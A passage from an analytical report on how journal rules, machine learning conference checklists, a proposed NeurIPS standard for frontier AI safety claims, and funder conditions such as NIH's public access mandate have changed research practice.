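The evidence suggests that journal policies can change what researchers do even without consistent enforcement. *Cognition* enforced its policy inconsistently and still got data statements from 78% of authors, and confidence intervals spread at a journal that merely recommended them. Anyone reading a paper can see whether its author has followed these practices. An author who leaves out a data statement therefore risks an awkward question from a reviewer, even if nobody is officially responsible for asking it.

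Checking matters more when failures are hard to see. The best evidence comes from comparing parts of the same rule, because the authors, journal and years are then the same. At *Cognition*, 78% of articles had a data statement but only 49% had usable data. Trial sponsors met a deadline that editors could check by looking up an entry, but many left the primary outcome blank or vague. Authors at *PLOS ONE* returned their checklists, which staff could count, but left most of the required details out of their papers.

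This suggests that editors should make as much of a rule as possible checkable with a yes or no, and pay for checks on the rest. They should also keep checklists short, since a reviewer can reasonably look for four items but will probably skim 38. Announcing a rule before the research begins gives authors a chance to change the study as well as the write-up, which neither of the animal research checklists did for papers already under way. If compliance takes a lot of work, rival journals should act together so that authors can't simply go elsewhere. The evidence for this last point is less direct, since medicine's editors never tried acting separately, and *Psychological Science* changed its rules alone without obvious harm. But confidence intervals take little effort to report, and a journal with a more demanding rule might have lost more authors.

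Journals introduce rules when editors and authors are already worried about a problem, so the practice a rule promotes would often have become more common anyway. Comparing a journal's own figures before and after a rule will therefore usually exaggerate the rule's effect. The raw figures for *Psychological Science* do so if its rule had little effect on other journals.

The evidence for the 2005 registration rule is also before-and-after, with no comparison group. It is still convincing because registrations jumped in the weeks around a deadline that the editors had set a year earlier, and the jump included thousands of trials from organisations that had registered almost none in the previous five years. A gradual change in attitudes would not produce a spike at the deadline. When a rule is followed by a slow rise over several years, a causal claim needs at least a comparison journal to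 be believable, and a randomised trial is much better. Journals are well placed to run such trials because they handle thousands of similar papers and can vary the instructions each author receives.

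## What happened when machine learning conferences set requirements?

Machine learning researchers publish most of their important work at conferences instead of in journals. A leading conference such as NeurIPS reviews full papers, rejects most of them and announces its decisions within a few months, while a journal may take a year or more. Researchers prefer conferences because results go out of date quickly. Hiring committees treat an acceptance at NeurIPS much as a medical school treats one at *The Lancet*. Conference organisers therefore have roughly the same power over authors as journal editors have in other fields.

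Machine learning conferences are less well placed to enforce requirements. A new team of programme chairs usually takes over each year, and reviewers have to judge thousands of papers by a fixed date. NeurIPS received 6,743 submissions in 2019 and over 9,400 in 2020. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2020) describes a 2014 experiment in which two groups of reviewers judged the same tenth of NeurIPS submissions. One group rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted, so a rule that relies on reviewers' judgement will probably affect similar papers differently.

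### The 2019 reproducibility programme

The first large attempt to change research through conference requirements concerned reproducibility. Researchers often could not repeat published results because papers left out details or came without code. Some new methods also seemed better than old ones only because their inventors had spent longer tuning the new ones. In 2019 NeurIPS introduced a checklist, a policy on sharing code, and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers.

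The checklist drew heavily on *Nature*'s checklist for the life sciences. Authors had to answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to questions such as whether they clearly described their algorithm and whether they defined their error bars, which show how much a result varies. They answered when they submitted the paper in May and again with the final version in October.

Some of the answers are hard to believe. On 87% of submissions, authors said they had clearly defined the statistics they reported, yet on 36% they said that error bars did not apply to their results. Only about 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical, which means many authors with experimental results must have decided that variation was irrelevant. Nobody systematically compared the answers with the papers, and only 34% of reviewers said that the answers helped them evaluate a submission.

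The code policy looks more successful. NeurIPS "expected" researchers to share code for new algorithms if their papers were accepted, but did not require it. The share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. That year the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) went further and told authors that code would count in its decisions, but only 67% of its accepted papers had code. Some researchers had objected that companies could not release proprietary software, but many industry authors who withheld their code at submission provided it after acceptance.

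Reviewers reported that code was available in 5,298 cases, that they looked at it in 2,255 and that it helped in 1,315. In the challenge, volunteers took on 173 papers, about 12% of those accepted. Many of the volunteers were students doing a course project. The challenge did check compliance, but it began after the final versions were due, when authors no longer risked losing the publication.

Pineau and colleagues helped to run the programme, and they acknowledged that they had no conclusive evidence that it improved the quality of papers.

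### What changed over ten years

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence. It covers all 56,800 main-conference papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. A language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each paper for seven items: a link to code, a public dataset, an explanation of how the data were split for training and testing, pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm), the hardware, the software versions and the experimental settings. The table covers only the papers that reported experiments, about 92% of the total.

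| Share of papers with | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A link to code | 13% | 69% |
| A public dataset | 68% | 91% |
| Both | 11% | 64% |
| Neither | 29% | 4% |
| At least five of the seven items | 8% | 43% |
| All seven items | 0.1% | 1.7% |

This is a much larger change than the change in psychology over a similar period. To find out whether checklists caused it, Coakley and colleagues fitted trend lines to each item at each conference before and after the conference introduced its checklist. They reasoned that if checklists worked, documentation should have improved faster afterwards. Seven items at five conferences gave 35 comparisons.

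Improvement was faster after the checklist in 15 of the 35 comparisons. If checklists had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, we would expect 17 or 18, and the chance of getting at least 15 would be 84%. These results provide no evidence that checklists sped up improvement.

The exception was hardware details, such as which processors the researchers used. The table shows the yearly rise, in percentage points, in the share of papers that included these details. AAAI and IJCAI are general AI conferences, and ICLR is the International Conference on Learning Representations.

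| Conference | Checklist introduced | Hardware, before | Hardware, after | Items that sped up, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 2019 | 0.8 | 11.7 | 5 |
| AAAI | 2021 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1 |
| IJCAI | 2021 | −0.3 | 1.2 | 4 |
| ICLR | 2022 (optional statement) | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3 |
| ICML | 2023 | 1.6 | 7.4 | 2 |

The share of NeurIPS papers that mention their hardware rose by about 11.7 points a year from 2019 to 2024, or nearly 60 points in total, so a rare practice became usual. The checklist is a plausible cause. Naming the processors takes one sentence but brings the author little benefit, so few would do it unless asked. Conflict-of-interest statements, which are about as easy to write, also became common quickly in psychology.

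Part of the rise may instead reflect growing interest in how much computing a result required, since hardware reporting also sped up a little at ICLR, whose guideline did not ask for it. Some of the rise may also come from the checklist's own text. From 2021, NeurIPS encouraged authors to print the completed checklist as an appendix, and the language model may have counted an answer there as documentation. When people checked 160 of the papers by hand, the model was right about hardware 97.5% of the time, so this is a serious problem only if the people also counted checklist answers.

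### Why the checklists may have done more than this

The main weakness of the test is that it compares only slopes. Suppose code sharing rises by 5 points a year, jumps by 20 points in the year of the checklist, and then rises by 5 points a year again. The slope is the same before and after, so the test would miss the whole effect. (The study of the data rule at *Cognition* avoided this problem by estimating the jump and the change in trend separately.) Code sharing at NeurIPS may have followed the pattern in this example. Its trend was about 5 points a year both before and after 2019, while the share that Pineau and colleagues reported rose by at least 24 points in the year of the new policy. But the two studies counted code differently, so we can't simply combine their figures.

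The test is also biased against finding that checklists affected practices that were already common. Most papers used public datasets by 2018, and growth in that share has to slow as it approaches 100%. Many researchers also submit to several of these conferences, so someone who started reporting more details for NeurIPS in 2019 probably did the same at ICML, where the "before" period runs until 2022. ICML's "after" period is only two years, too short to establish a trend.

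The result changes little if the count includes only the 26 of the 35 items that the conferences asked for. The trend sped up for 12 of those 26, which is still slightly under half. It also sped up for three of the other nine, which could have hidden an effect in the full count.

The study shows that most of the growth in code sharing did not depend on checklists, though it does not show that checklists are useless. The share of papers with code was already rising by 4.5 to 5.7 percentage points a year at each of the five conferences before it introduced its checklist, as we would expect of a practice that benefits the researchers who adopt it.

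We should also be cautious about the study's estimate that 64% of papers were reproducible in 2024, up from 28% in 2014. Coakley and colleagues did not try to reproduce anything. They borrowed success rates from an earlier replication study, 86% for papers with both code and public data and 33% for papers with only public data, and multiplied these by the share of papers of each kind. For 2024 the calculation is:

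0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% ≈ 64%

The 86% comes from six successes in seven attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to nearly 100%. The language model also counted links to code without checking whether the links worked or the code was complete.

### The broader impact statement

In 2020 NeurIPS asked for a section in every paper on the work's "ethical aspects and future societal consequences", both good and bad. Unlike reproducibility, which helps other researchers, this section was mainly for the benefit of people outside the field. It did not count towards the page limit, and researchers with very theoretical papers could write that it did not apply. Chairs asked reviewers to check whether the section was adequate, but said they would not reject a paper because of it alone.

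*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. About 10% of authors opted out, with a rate of 25% for theory papers and 2% for applied ones, so most theorists wrote something even though the rules excused them. The average statement was 169 words long, similar to the 191-word example NeurIPS had given authors.

A few authors did far more. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper had the longest statement, at 4,337 words, and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use. Some of its authors had worked mainly on analysing those harms, whereas an academic team of three usually has nobody to spare for that work.

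Ashurst and colleagues also counted words to see whether authors preferred to discuss benefits. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times, while synonyms of "strength" were about twice as common as synonyms of "limitation". This is a crude measure, since "positive" can describe a test result, and an author can describe a harm without using any of these words. But *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara et al., 2021) came to a similar conclusion from a reading of 300 of the statements. Some authors left out harms or said there were none. Those who discussed consequences often chose familiar subjects, such as bias (24% of statements), robustness (21%) and privacy (19%). Only 6% discussed effects on jobs.

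Authors' attitudes help explain the short statements. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers, about three-quarters of whom had submitted a paper to the conference. A large majority of those who had submitted spent less than two hours on the statement. More than 75% believed it had no influence on the decision, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge it. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others said the exercise made them think about consequences they would otherwise have ignored. The sample is small and was recruited through social media and mailing lists, so the survey mostly shows the range of reactions.

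In terms of the earlier model of adoption, the expected penalty for a poor statement was close to zero, so it was sensible for authors to write only a paragraph. Many also lacked the knowledge to write a better one. When asked what would have helped most, 92% of survey respondents chose examples of good statements.

NeurIPS dropped the separate impact statement after one year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, that year's programme chairs, explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021) that authors wanted more guidance and more freedom over where to discuss impacts. The chairs merged the reproducibility checklist and the impact requirement into a single checklist, which asked authors whether they had discussed potential negative impacts. Authors could answer "no" without risking rejection. Any discussion now counted towards the page limit, which the chairs raised to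 nine pages to make room.

The new question is clearer than the old requirement because it is specifically about harms. But authors can also use the ninth page for another experiment, which is more likely to impress reviewers. The change also made uptake harder to measure, because authors can now discuss harms anywhere in the paper. We therefore can't tell from the 2020 statements whether authors wrote more or less about harms under the checklist.

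### What ethics reviewers did

NeurIPS also introduced ethics review in 2020, and it affected the outcome for a few papers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that ordinary reviewers could flag a paper, and if its technical reviews were strong, the chairs passed it to a group of ethics advisers. The chairs forwarded 13 papers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic datasets.

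Of the 13 papers, 11 faced rejection or compulsory changes, but the advisers saw only about one submission in 700. Reviewers with little training in ethics first had to notice a problem and flag the paper. The low number of flags could mean that few papers raised serious concerns or that reviewers overlooked them, and these figures don't show which.

Timing also limits what a conference can achieve. University ethics boards can change research on people because they approve it before it starts, whereas conference reviewers see the work after it is finished. Prunkl and colleagues cite a 2015 networking paper whose authors had used thousands of people's browsers to study internet censorship without their knowledge. After long debates, the conference published the paper with a statement of its ethical concerns at the top.

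Rejecting a paper may not keep dangerous material private. NeurIPS allows authors to post papers online before or during review, so the public can often read a method before any ethics reviewer does. Rejection can still discourage researchers from doing similar work, by making that work less useful for their careers.

### The rules in 2025 and 2026

The NeurIPS rules have changed little since 2021. In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) still requires a completed checklist. It tells reviewers that answering "no" to a checklist question is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and asks them to reward authors who are open about possible harms. Ethics reviewers can comment on papers but cannot reject them, though the programme chairs can in extreme cases. NeurIPS also tells authors, in a code of ethics, to consider foreseeable misuse and to release high-risk models with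 safeguards, but the code doesn't require any particular safety evaluation.

NeurIPS is much stricter about some other rules. It may reject a paper without review if the authors shrank the margins. Researchers who are late with their reviewing duties temporarily lose access to the reviews of their papers, and grossly negligent reviewers may have their papers rejected. The conference can evidently penalise thousands of authors when the violation is easy to see and the organisers care enough. A discussion of harm is harder to judge than a margin, but reviewers could easily see if the discussion was missing.

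A newer rule for datasets is easier to enforce. Researchers who submit a dataset to the conference's Evaluations and Datasets Track already had to describe it in a standard machine-readable file. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) announced in May that the file must also cover the data's limitations, possible biases and intended use, among other things. NeurIPS provides an online editor for the file and a program that checks whether it is complete, and NeurIPS flags submissions with missing information. As with the 2005 registration rule, though, a program can detect an empty field but not a vague or misleading answer.

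Conferences on natural language processing, which studies how computers handle text and speech, are trying public disclosure instead. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that EMNLP, one of the largest of these conferences, and later conferences in the same family would publish authors' completed checklists with their papers. The checklist covers data, computing resources and potential impacts. A misleading answer could already lead to rejection without full review, and readers can now compare the answers with the paper. Authors may therefore take more care, but they may also learn to give safe, uninformative answers.

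The requirements that Coakley and colleagues list for the two other leading machine learning conferences, ICML and ICLR, concern reproducibility. ICML added its checklist to the paper guidelines in 2023. ICLR invited a reproducibility statement in 2022 but did not require one.

### A proposal for safety claims

None of these rules deals specifically with papers that claim an advanced model is safe. In May 2026, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues proposed one in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. They argue that the most important claims about AI are often the hardest to check. A paper on image recognition usually comes with code and a standard test set, but a developer that reports finding no dangerous biological capabilities in its model may publish neither the questions it asked nor the score that would have counted as dangerous.

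The proposal covers claims that a highly capable model is safe enough, that its safeguards are adequate or that it falls below some threshold of danger. A benchmark score alone would not count, but one used to argue for releasing the model would. A model would qualify if its training used more than 10^25 operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. Smaller models would also qualify if the paper reported a test for certain dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping people make weapons. This should stop authors from avoiding the rule by testing a small but dangerous model.

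Authors would submit a claim inventory listing each safety claim and the evidence a reader would need to evaluate it. They would also state exactly which version of the model they tested, under what conditions, and how the test might differ from real use. Each claim would then go into one of three tiers.

| Tier | When it applies | What authors must share | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
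| Public | Release adds no serious risk | Everything needed to rerun the test | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
| Controlled | Release is risky but confidential review is possible | Full materials with a confidential panel or approved auditors, and a summary with the public | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | A public explanation of why | Background only, not a case for release |

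Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate this with an invented model. Its developer claims that, when tested on 2,400 private questions, the model gave too little help with weapons to cross a danger threshold. A panel reads the questions and finds the claim adequately supported, but adds that the automated judge disagreed with people about 8% of the time. A second claim, about a public set of questions, goes in the public tier. The developer also mentions that 90 days of monitoring suggested no increase in incidents. Outsiders cannot check this, so the paper can include it only as context.

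The plan has three stages:

- **First year:** NeurIPS adds five questions to its checklist, and ordinary reviewers check whether the inventory is complete and coherent.
- **Second year:** A confidential panel of five to seven people reviews at most five papers.
- **Third year:** Accepted papers carry a label showing their tier, and penalties begin.

Authors who justified their tier poorly would first have to revise the paper. If they refused to move a claim to a more suitable tier, the conference would formally treat that claim as weaker. The conference would reject papers whose authors requested confidential review in bad faith.

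### Objections to the proposal

Critics could object that some tests are dangerous to publish, since a list of questions that reliably measures whether a model can help build a weapon might also help someone build one. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that only the public tier requires publication, and that medical ethics boards already review private patient records in confidence. This resolves most of the problem, but restricted cases remain difficult because a developer may have excellent evidence that it cannot legally or safely show to anyone outside. Its claim would then count for no more than a claim with poor evidence. That seems reasonable for a scientific conference, whose readers cannot tell the two apart, but it could discourage developers from reporting their most sensitive tests.

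Confidential reviewers might also leak material or favour a company they hope to work for. The proposal would exclude anyone who had written a paper with the authors in the past five years or had recently received money from their company, and would record who opened which files. These rules are sensible, but stricter rules will make the panel harder to fill, because few people can judge a test for biological weapons and many of them have worked with a frontier developer.

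Reviewer workload is a more serious constraint. The first question, whether the paper makes a safety claim, takes minutes, and most authors could stop there. A full inventory might take several hours. The panel would need 40 to 60 hours per paper, so a pilot of five papers would take 200 to 300 hours. If 1% of the 4,035 papers in the main NeurIPS track in 2024 had needed the panel, it would have had to spend 1,600 to 2,400 hours on them within one review period. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest sending less dangerous material to a single reviewer and sharing the rest among government institutes and independent evaluators. That might work, but those organisations also have their own models to test.

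In the first year, reviewers would avoid this burden by checking only that an inventory exists and makes sense. That is more than *PLOS ONE* did with the ARRIVE checklist, but much less than testing whether a claim is true. An author could also answer "no" to the first question and hope that no reviewer noticed. The first year would still be useful for finding out how many papers make such claims.

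The precedents for the proposal are weaker than Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest. They write that the 2019 checklist raised the baseline for sharing code and data, but the people who ran that programme did not claim to have shown this, and Coakley and colleagues found no sign of it a month after the proposal appeared. The claim inventory is partly modelled on the 2020 impact statement, which most authors treated as a short writing task. Neither earlier requirement carried a penalty for a poor answer, so the proposed penalties could make a difference, which is a reason to introduce them sooner than the third year.

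Companies might also respond by submitting fewer papers. It is somewhat reassuring that NeurIPS submissions rose by nearly 40% in the year of the code policy, but they had been growing at about that rate for years and the policy was voluntary. A compulsory rule at one conference could lead authors to submit to another. The medical editors avoided this in 2005 by setting a common date. ICML and ICLR would be invited to join only in the third year, and it would be better to ask them at the start.

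Even a joint rule would bind only authors who want to publish at a conference. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies value the legitimacy of peer review and that regulators give it weight. Their argument probably holds for new methods, which companies often publish at conferences. It is less convincing for claims that a particular model is safe to release, because developers make those claims in a system card on release day, months before a conference could review them. If the conference objected, the developer could withdraw the paper and leave the system card unchanged.

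## How much can funders change?

Funders commit money before research begins and often pay it in yearly instalments, whereas conferences review research only once it is finished. Funders can therefore make a safety practice a condition of all their grants, which affects even researchers with no interest in it. They can also offer money for work on a chosen subject, but this mostly attracts people who are willing to work on it.

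The clearest record of a grant condition comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), one of the world's largest research funders. NIH wanted anyone to be able to read the papers it paid for. Over eight years, it first asked researchers to share their papers, then required them to, and then withheld money from those who didn't.

### From a request to a penalty

In May 2005, NIH asked researchers to deposit their accepted manuscripts in PubMed Central, its free online archive. It built a website for submitting them, let publishers deposit papers for their authors, and held dozens of meetings with universities, publishers and patient groups. By the end of that year, according to Open Access News' *NIH report to Congress* (2006), the archive had received 1,636 of the 43,000 papers the request covered.

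Congress then made deposit compulsory for papers accepted from 7 April 2008, though the archive could delay their release for up to a year after publication. NIH (2009) estimated that the deposit rate rose from 19% under the request to 56% in the first five months of the requirement. Poynder's *Open Access Mandates* (2012) gives later figures from before enforcement, and NIH's *Plan for Increasing Access to Scientific Publications and Digital Scientific Data* (2015) gives the figure after enforcement.

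| Policy | Date | Share of papers deposited |
|---|---|---|
| Request | May to December 2005 | 4% |
| Request | May 2005 to December 2007 | 19% |
| Requirement | April to August 2008 | 56% |
| Requirement | End of 2009 | 70% |
| Requirement | 2012 | 75% |
| Requirement with delayed payments | May 2014 | 83% |

NIH changed how it counted over the years, so small differences between the rows mean little. In an independent count, *Examining the Impact of the National Institutes of Health Public Access Policy* found that 72.4% of a sample of NIH-funded articles from 2009 were in the archive, close to the official figure.

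The largest jump came when the request became a requirement, even though NIH did little to punish anyone for another five years. NIH (2008) told researchers that staff would email them about papers that broke the rule. But deposit was now a legal condition of the grant, which gave universities a reason to help. University libraries explained the rule to staff and sometimes submitted manuscripts for them, and grant offices sent out guidance. Thousands of journals also submitted manuscripts for their authors. Much of the increase therefore came from other people doing the work, which is good for uptake but makes the increase weaker evidence of how researchers respond to a rule.

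By 2012 the rate had almost stopped rising. That November, NIH's *Upcoming Changes to Public Access Policy Reporting Requirements* (2012) announced a penalty. NIH pays many grants a year at a time, and researchers send a progress report before each payment. The electronic version of the report draws its list of papers from a database that also tracks whether each paper complies. If one doesn't, the researcher gets an automatic email, and NIH delays the next payment until the researcher deposits the paper or gives a good reason for not doing so. (NIH's example of a good reason is that the paper's only author has died.)

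Researchers responded before the penalty began in July 2013. *NIH Sees Surge in Open-Access Manuscripts* (Price, 2013) reports that authors approved more than 10,000 manuscripts for the archive in May 2013, up from an average of 5,100 a month in 2011–12. By May 2014 the archive held about 424,000 of the 512,000 papers published between July 2008 and October 2013. At the 2012 rate of 75% it would have held 384,000, so enforcement may have brought in around 40,000 papers.

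Some of those papers might have arrived without the penalty, because NIH also made it easier for researchers to track their papers around the same time. The penalty also gave researchers a reason to leave non-compliant papers off their progress reports. Such omissions should not have distorted the official rate much, because NIH reminded researchers to list everything and searched the acknowledgements of published papers for its grants.

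The penalty was mild, since researchers still got their money once they complied, but it was hard to avoid because software checked every paper they listed. The policy cost NIH $4 million to $4.5 million a year, or about $50 per paper.

### Funders with weaker enforcement

The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, began withholding payments at about the same time. According to Physics Today's *Funding agencies punish researchers who don’t comply with open-access policy* (2014), compliance among its researchers rose from 55% in March 2012 to 69% two years later. Wellcome withheld only 63 payments in a year, so most of the increase probably came from researchers who wanted to avoid the penalty.

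The Canadian Institutes of Health Research has required free access to the papers it funds since 2008 but, unlike NIH, has not withheld money. In 2018, Vincent Larivière and Cassidy Sugimoto used software to look for free copies of papers supported by different funders. They found free copies of about 60% of the Canadian funder's papers from 2014 and 40% of those from 2017, compared with more than 85% of NIH-funded papers.

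In *Do authors of research funded by the Canadian Institutes of Health Research*, Scaffidi, Elsolh and colleagues (2021) repeated the Canadian count by hand and found much higher rates, 79.6% for 2014 and 70.3% for 2017. Software misses some free copies, and authors or journals may have released others since the first count. The decline is less certain than those two years suggest. For 2014 and 2015 together, 76.5% of papers were free, compared with 74.5% for the next two years, a difference that could easily be chance.

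Even by the higher count, the Canadian rate was lower than NIH's. Penalties are a plausible reason, but the funders also differed in other ways. In 2015 the Canadian funder stopped requiring authors to deposit papers immediately and allowed them a year, which made it easier to forget. NIH also had a well-established archive and help from thousands of journals. The before-and-after comparisons at Wellcome and NIH are better evidence for penalties, though neither had a control group.

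Many funders have never tried to enforce their rules consistently. The US Government Accountability Office found that eleven federal agencies had not fully set up ways to make researchers comply with public access requirements. Officials blamed a lack of resources and the difficulty of tracking papers.

### Harder conditions

Free access became more expensive when NIH abolished the one-year delay in July 2025 and required researchers to make papers free as soon as they are published. *Federal Research* (GAO, 2026) found that most of the commercial publishers interviewed would respond by charging federally funded authors. The delay had let publishers sell subscriptions to new papers, and they doubted that libraries would pay for papers that were free from the first day.

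A grant condition can depend on organisations that the funder doesn't control. GAO estimated that the agencies it reviewed spent about $295 million on publishing charges in 2024. If publishers had charged for every paper, the bill would have been $607 million to $715 million. NIH has considered capping the charges it will cover. A funder that required independent tests of a commercial AI model would also depend on the company, which would have to give the testers access and could set its own terms.

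Data sharing is harder to enforce than manuscript archiving because a dataset can be in an archive and still be incomplete, or useless without an explanation. NIH had a data-sharing policy from 2003, but in 2015 it was still only promising to "explore" a general requirement to publish the data behind each paper. Since January 2023, it has required researchers to submit a plan for managing and sharing their data and to follow the plan once NIH approves it.

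NIH staff have since evaluated more than 1,100 of these plans and found most of them acceptable, according to University of Miami's *NIH Data Management and Sharing Policy*. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many researchers later shared their data. The experience of journals suggests that the proportion who share data will be lower than the proportion with acceptable plans.

In 2026, NIH shortened the plans. Duke University Medical Center Library's *2026 Data Sharing Changes* (2026) explains that applicants have had to use the new format since 25 May, although the duty to share is the same. Duke University Libraries' *Changes to Federal Data Management and Sharing Plans* (2026) describes yes-or-no questions and a table of at most 100 words that lists the types of data and where researchers may share them. Existing grants have also had to move to this format since October 2026,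 according to University of Iowa Libraries' *Introduction to NIH Data Management and Sharing Policy and Plans*. If a plan names an archive, an official can later look there for the data, which is much easier than judging several paragraphs about what researchers intend to do.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) went further in January 2026. It now expects researchers to share the data behind a paper on publication, and they have to ask for any exception. This should make failures to share easier to spot, because an official can check each paper for either a dataset or an approved exception.

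There is much less evidence on whether funders can spread preregistration. Experts at a 2025 workshop proposed randomised trials of preregistration and of new funder policies (Aiken, Tananbaum and colleagues, 2025, *Opportunities in Open Science, Metascience, and Artificial Intelligence*). Funders could run such trials fairly cheaply by attaching a condition to a random half of their new grants.

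### Paying for safety research

Most funders who care about AI safety have instead offered money for safety research. The NSF began a $20 million programme on safe learning systems in 2023, partly funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. In 2025, Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research, and Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, put $10 million into 27 projects. Britain's AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project the same year with £15 million from several governments, companies and charities. These four programmes total about $90 million. The funders also spend money on safety in other ways, and some of the programmes have since grown or ended.

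The NSF programme did include one useful condition, which excluded proposals that would make a system safer only as a by-product of better ordinary performance. This addresses the worry that researchers will relabel capability work as safety work, although reviewers still have to tell the two apart.

Evidence from medicine suggests that changing what established researchers study is expensive. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) examined how scientists responded when NIH offered grants on particular topics, and found that it took a lot of money to persuade a scientist to move even to a slightly different topic. A biologist who changes subject has to learn new methods and may have to replace equipment. Machine learning researchers would probably need less money to switch, because much of their work uses the same software and chips whatever the topic.

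A list of funded projects can't show how many researchers switched to safety work because of the funding, since some would have done the same work with other money. A better test would use regression discontinuity to compare how many safety papers applicants just above and just below a grant's cutoff score published over the next three years. Funders already have the scores needed for this.

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) call existing funding inadequate. For *Expert Survey*, they asked specialists where more money would help. Of 515 researchers invited, 53 rated some of 105 research areas on whether solving their main problems would greatly reduce severe harm, and on whether $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. All but one of the 53 rated at least one area highly on both. Tests for dangerous abilities received especially high ratings, and the survey recommends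 that funders pay for independent tests.

These ratings are weak evidence, because some of the highest came from only three or four people. The researchers also invited many respondents for having written leading papers in the areas on the list, and few people would consider $10 million for their own subject a waste. The researchers did not ask whether the money would change how anyone outside these specialities works. A grant for better biological tests may produce an excellent test that most machine learning researchers never run, although it could make the test cheap enough for a funder to require later.

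### Conditions on ordinary grants

*Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein et al., 2021) describes a condition that Stanford University tried attaching to funding for ordinary AI research. Applicants to one of the university's AI grant programmes had to state how their project might harm society and what they would do about it. A panel of academics from several fields discussed the statement with them, and the programme released no money until the process was complete.

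In a survey after the first year, 58% of responding researchers felt that the review had influenced their project's design, and all respondents were willing to go through it again. The sample was small, so the true share influenced could be anywhere from 37% to 77%. Respondents may also have been generous because their colleagues ran the review. Still, the review came early enough to change a project's design, unlike the conference impact statement.

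The Stanford review needs a panel to discuss every project, which would be hard for a national funder with thousands of grants. NIH's approach would be cheaper. A funder could require a safety evaluation for any model that researchers release under a grant, ask them to post the results in a public archive, and delay the next payment if the report is missing. Software could check that each report exists, and specialists could judge the quality of a random sample. Without the specialist review, the funder would probably get the equivalent of *PLOS ONE*'s completed checklists.

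The condition should also depend on the project. A proof about how fast an algorithm converges doesn't need a test for knowledge of weapons, and theorists who had to submit such a test would soon treat the whole requirement as paperwork.

### How far grants reach

A grant condition can affect many more papers than the number of grant holders suggests. NIH's rule covers any paper that its money directly supported, even in part. Suppose that a similar condition covered 30% of machine learning authors, and that papers had five authors drawn at random. The share of papers with at least one such author would be:

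1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

The real share would be lower, because co-authors often work in the same laboratory and depend on the same grants. But funders could still plausibly reach a large share of conference papers, especially if several adopted the same condition.

Funders can influence far less of the computing power. With $40 million, a funder could rent about 2,300 advanced AI chips for a year at $2 an hour each. xAI opened a single data centre in 2024 with about 100,000 comparable chips, so the funder would have about 2% of that site's capacity and well under 1% of the whole industry's. Public supercomputers change this only slightly. Isambard-AI, which Britain opened in 2025, has about 5,400 chips.

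Stanford's *AI Index Report* (2025) found that nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 came from industry. Delaying a grant would put little pressure on a frontier developer, but funders can still influence companies indirectly by paying for tests that companies might use or by supporting researchers who later work for them.

### Computing power as a condition

Academic researchers often can't afford the chips they need, so free computing time may be a better incentive than a slightly larger grant. Some safety programmes already provide it, including the Alignment Project, which offers cloud computing credits as well as money. O'Brien and colleagues recommend subsidising access to advanced models through schemes such as the National AI Research Resource pilot, an American programme that gives researchers computing time.

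A provider of computing time could require a safety practice from everyone who uses it, including researchers doing ordinary capability work. It could also supply the extra computing time the practice needs. For example, if a project needs 10,000 chip-hours, the provider could give it 10,500 and reserve the extra 500 for a safety evaluation. The researcher could then run the evaluation without giving up any experiments, though somebody would still need time to do the work.

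This arrangement could also make preregistration more credible in machine learning. A provider that controls the computers could ask for the plan before releasing computing time, and its records would show when each experiment ran. Researchers could still try the experiment on other machines first, but that would be difficult if it were too large for their own laboratory.

The value of the free computing time limits how much a provider can ask in return. At $2 an hour, 10,000 chip-hours are worth $20,000. A laboratory would probably accept a few days of extra work for that, but if meeting the condition took a student six months, the laboratory would do better to rent the chips itself.

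## Does reform have to wait for a new generation?

Badges, journal rules and grant conditions are all meant to change how working researchers behave. But the physicist Max Planck wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents "eventually die, and a new generation grows up that is familiar ...", not because they are convinced. If safety practices spread the same way, reformers should focus on teaching students and expect to wait decades.

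### Were older scientists slower to change?

David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Planck's claim in *Planck's Principle* (1978) by studying how scientists responded to Darwin's theory of evolution. According to Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, they tracked the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859, when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, to 1869. Scientists who held out tended to be somewhat older, but age explained less than a tenth of the variation in who accepted evolution.

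Older geologists accepted plate tectonics, the theory that the continents ride on moving plates, sooner than younger ones did. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* (Sobchuk and Beheim, 2025) suggests that the older geologists could risk an unorthodox opinion because their jobs were more secure.

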